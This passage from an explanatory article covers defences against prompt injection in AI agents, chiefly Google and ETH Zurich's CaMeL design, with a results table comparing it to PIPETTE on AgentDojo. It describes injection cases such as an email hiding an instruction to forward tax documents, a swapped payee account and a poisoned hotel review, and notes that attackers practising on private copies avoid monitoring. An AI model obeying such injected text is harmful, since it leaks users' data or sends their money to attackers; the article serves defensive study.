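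OpenAI also limits the damage by advising Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of websites unless a task requires access, and to give it narrow tasks instead of asking it to review all emails and take whatever action is needed. Atlas asks for confirmation before certain consequential actions, such as making a purchase or sending an email, so an attacker who has fooled the model still needs the user's approval for these. OpenAI tells users to read the requests carefully.

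Monitoring can also help. Attackers usually have to refine an injection before it works, so failed or unusual tool calls may reveal an attack early. An attacker who practises on a private copy of the agent leaves fewer such traces.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, builds the missing separation around the model. It uses two language models and an ordinary program. Suppose that a user asks an agent to pay the latest invoice from a builder. The first model, which He and colleagues call privileged, sees only this request and writes a plan as a short computer program:

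1. Find the latest email from the builder.
2. Extract the amount and the account number.
3. Pay that amount to that account.

The ordinary program carries out the steps. For the second step, it passes the email to another model, the quarantined model, which reads the text and returns the amount and the account number but has no access to tools. The privileged model never reads the email. A hidden instruction in the email to forward the user's tax documents may affect the quarantined model's output, but it cannot add a fourth step to the plan.

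Separating the two models does not protect the payment, because an attacker could put a different account number in the email. CaMeL therefore labels each piece of data with its source and checks the labels before every tool call. A developer might set a policy that allows payments only to accounts the user has saved. CaMeL would then block a payment to an account number that came from an email, or ask the user first. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a *sandbox*, which restricts the actions a program can take but not the data it uses. If a sandbox allows the agent to send email, an injection can still make the agent send out private data in a plausible message.

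When the plan is fixed in advance, the text that the agent reads cannot make it call a tool that the plan leaves out or a policy forbids. This holds however skilled or persistent the attacker is, because an ordinary program enforces the limits and neither model has to recognise an attack. Like a certificate for an image classifier, the guarantee covers only what its designers specified. The program that runs the plan also has to be free of errors, and the policies have to forbid every harmful action.

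### What CaMeL costs and leaves open

He and colleagues compared CaMeL with their own method on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace from the twelve-defence study. The attack figures are averages over five static attacks.

| Model and defence | Attacks that succeed | User's tasks finished under attack | Tasks finished without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, CaMeL | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
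| Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE | 0.5% | 57.9% | 65.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 13.5% | 33.1% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CaMeL | 1.3% | 28.0% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PIPETTE | 0.4% | 39.1% | 41.2% |

Without an attack, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by about four percentage points on one model and did not change it on the other. Under attack, the drop was five to seven points. Small models like these fail many of the tasks anyway, so the drop could be different for a stronger model.

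PIPETTE does at least as well as CaMeL on every measure, but the comparison uses static attacks, which favour a trained defence. A new kind of injection might defeat the trained model, whereas CaMeL's restrictions would still apply. The attack success rate against CaMeL was slightly above zero. An attack can succeed if the plan already includes the tool call the attacker wants and no policy stops the attacker's data from supplying the call's arguments.

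The larger drawback is that some requests do not fit the design at all. If a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in their manager's latest email, nobody can write the plan without reading the email. An agent that researches a question on the web has the same difficulty, because each page affects where it should look next. He and colleagues note that CaMeL can block legitimate tool calls that depend on what the agent has read.

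CaMeL also does not check whether the information it passes on is true. If a user asks for a summary of a hotel's reviews, an injection in one review could make the quarantined model return a false summary. No tool does anything it shouldn't, but the user may still book a bad hotel.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* also identifies a weakness in the restricted form of Python that CaMeL uses to write its plans. Errors can still change the order of the steps, and programs can inspect themselves, which makes it hard to prove where information can flow. The paper recommends replacing Python with a language designed for security that limits repetition and allows only simple conditions.

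Someone also has to write a policy for every tool. A loose policy on payments would allow a payment to an attacker's account, while a strict one would require the user to confirm every new payee. A user who has approved fifty genuine requests may approve the next one without reading it.
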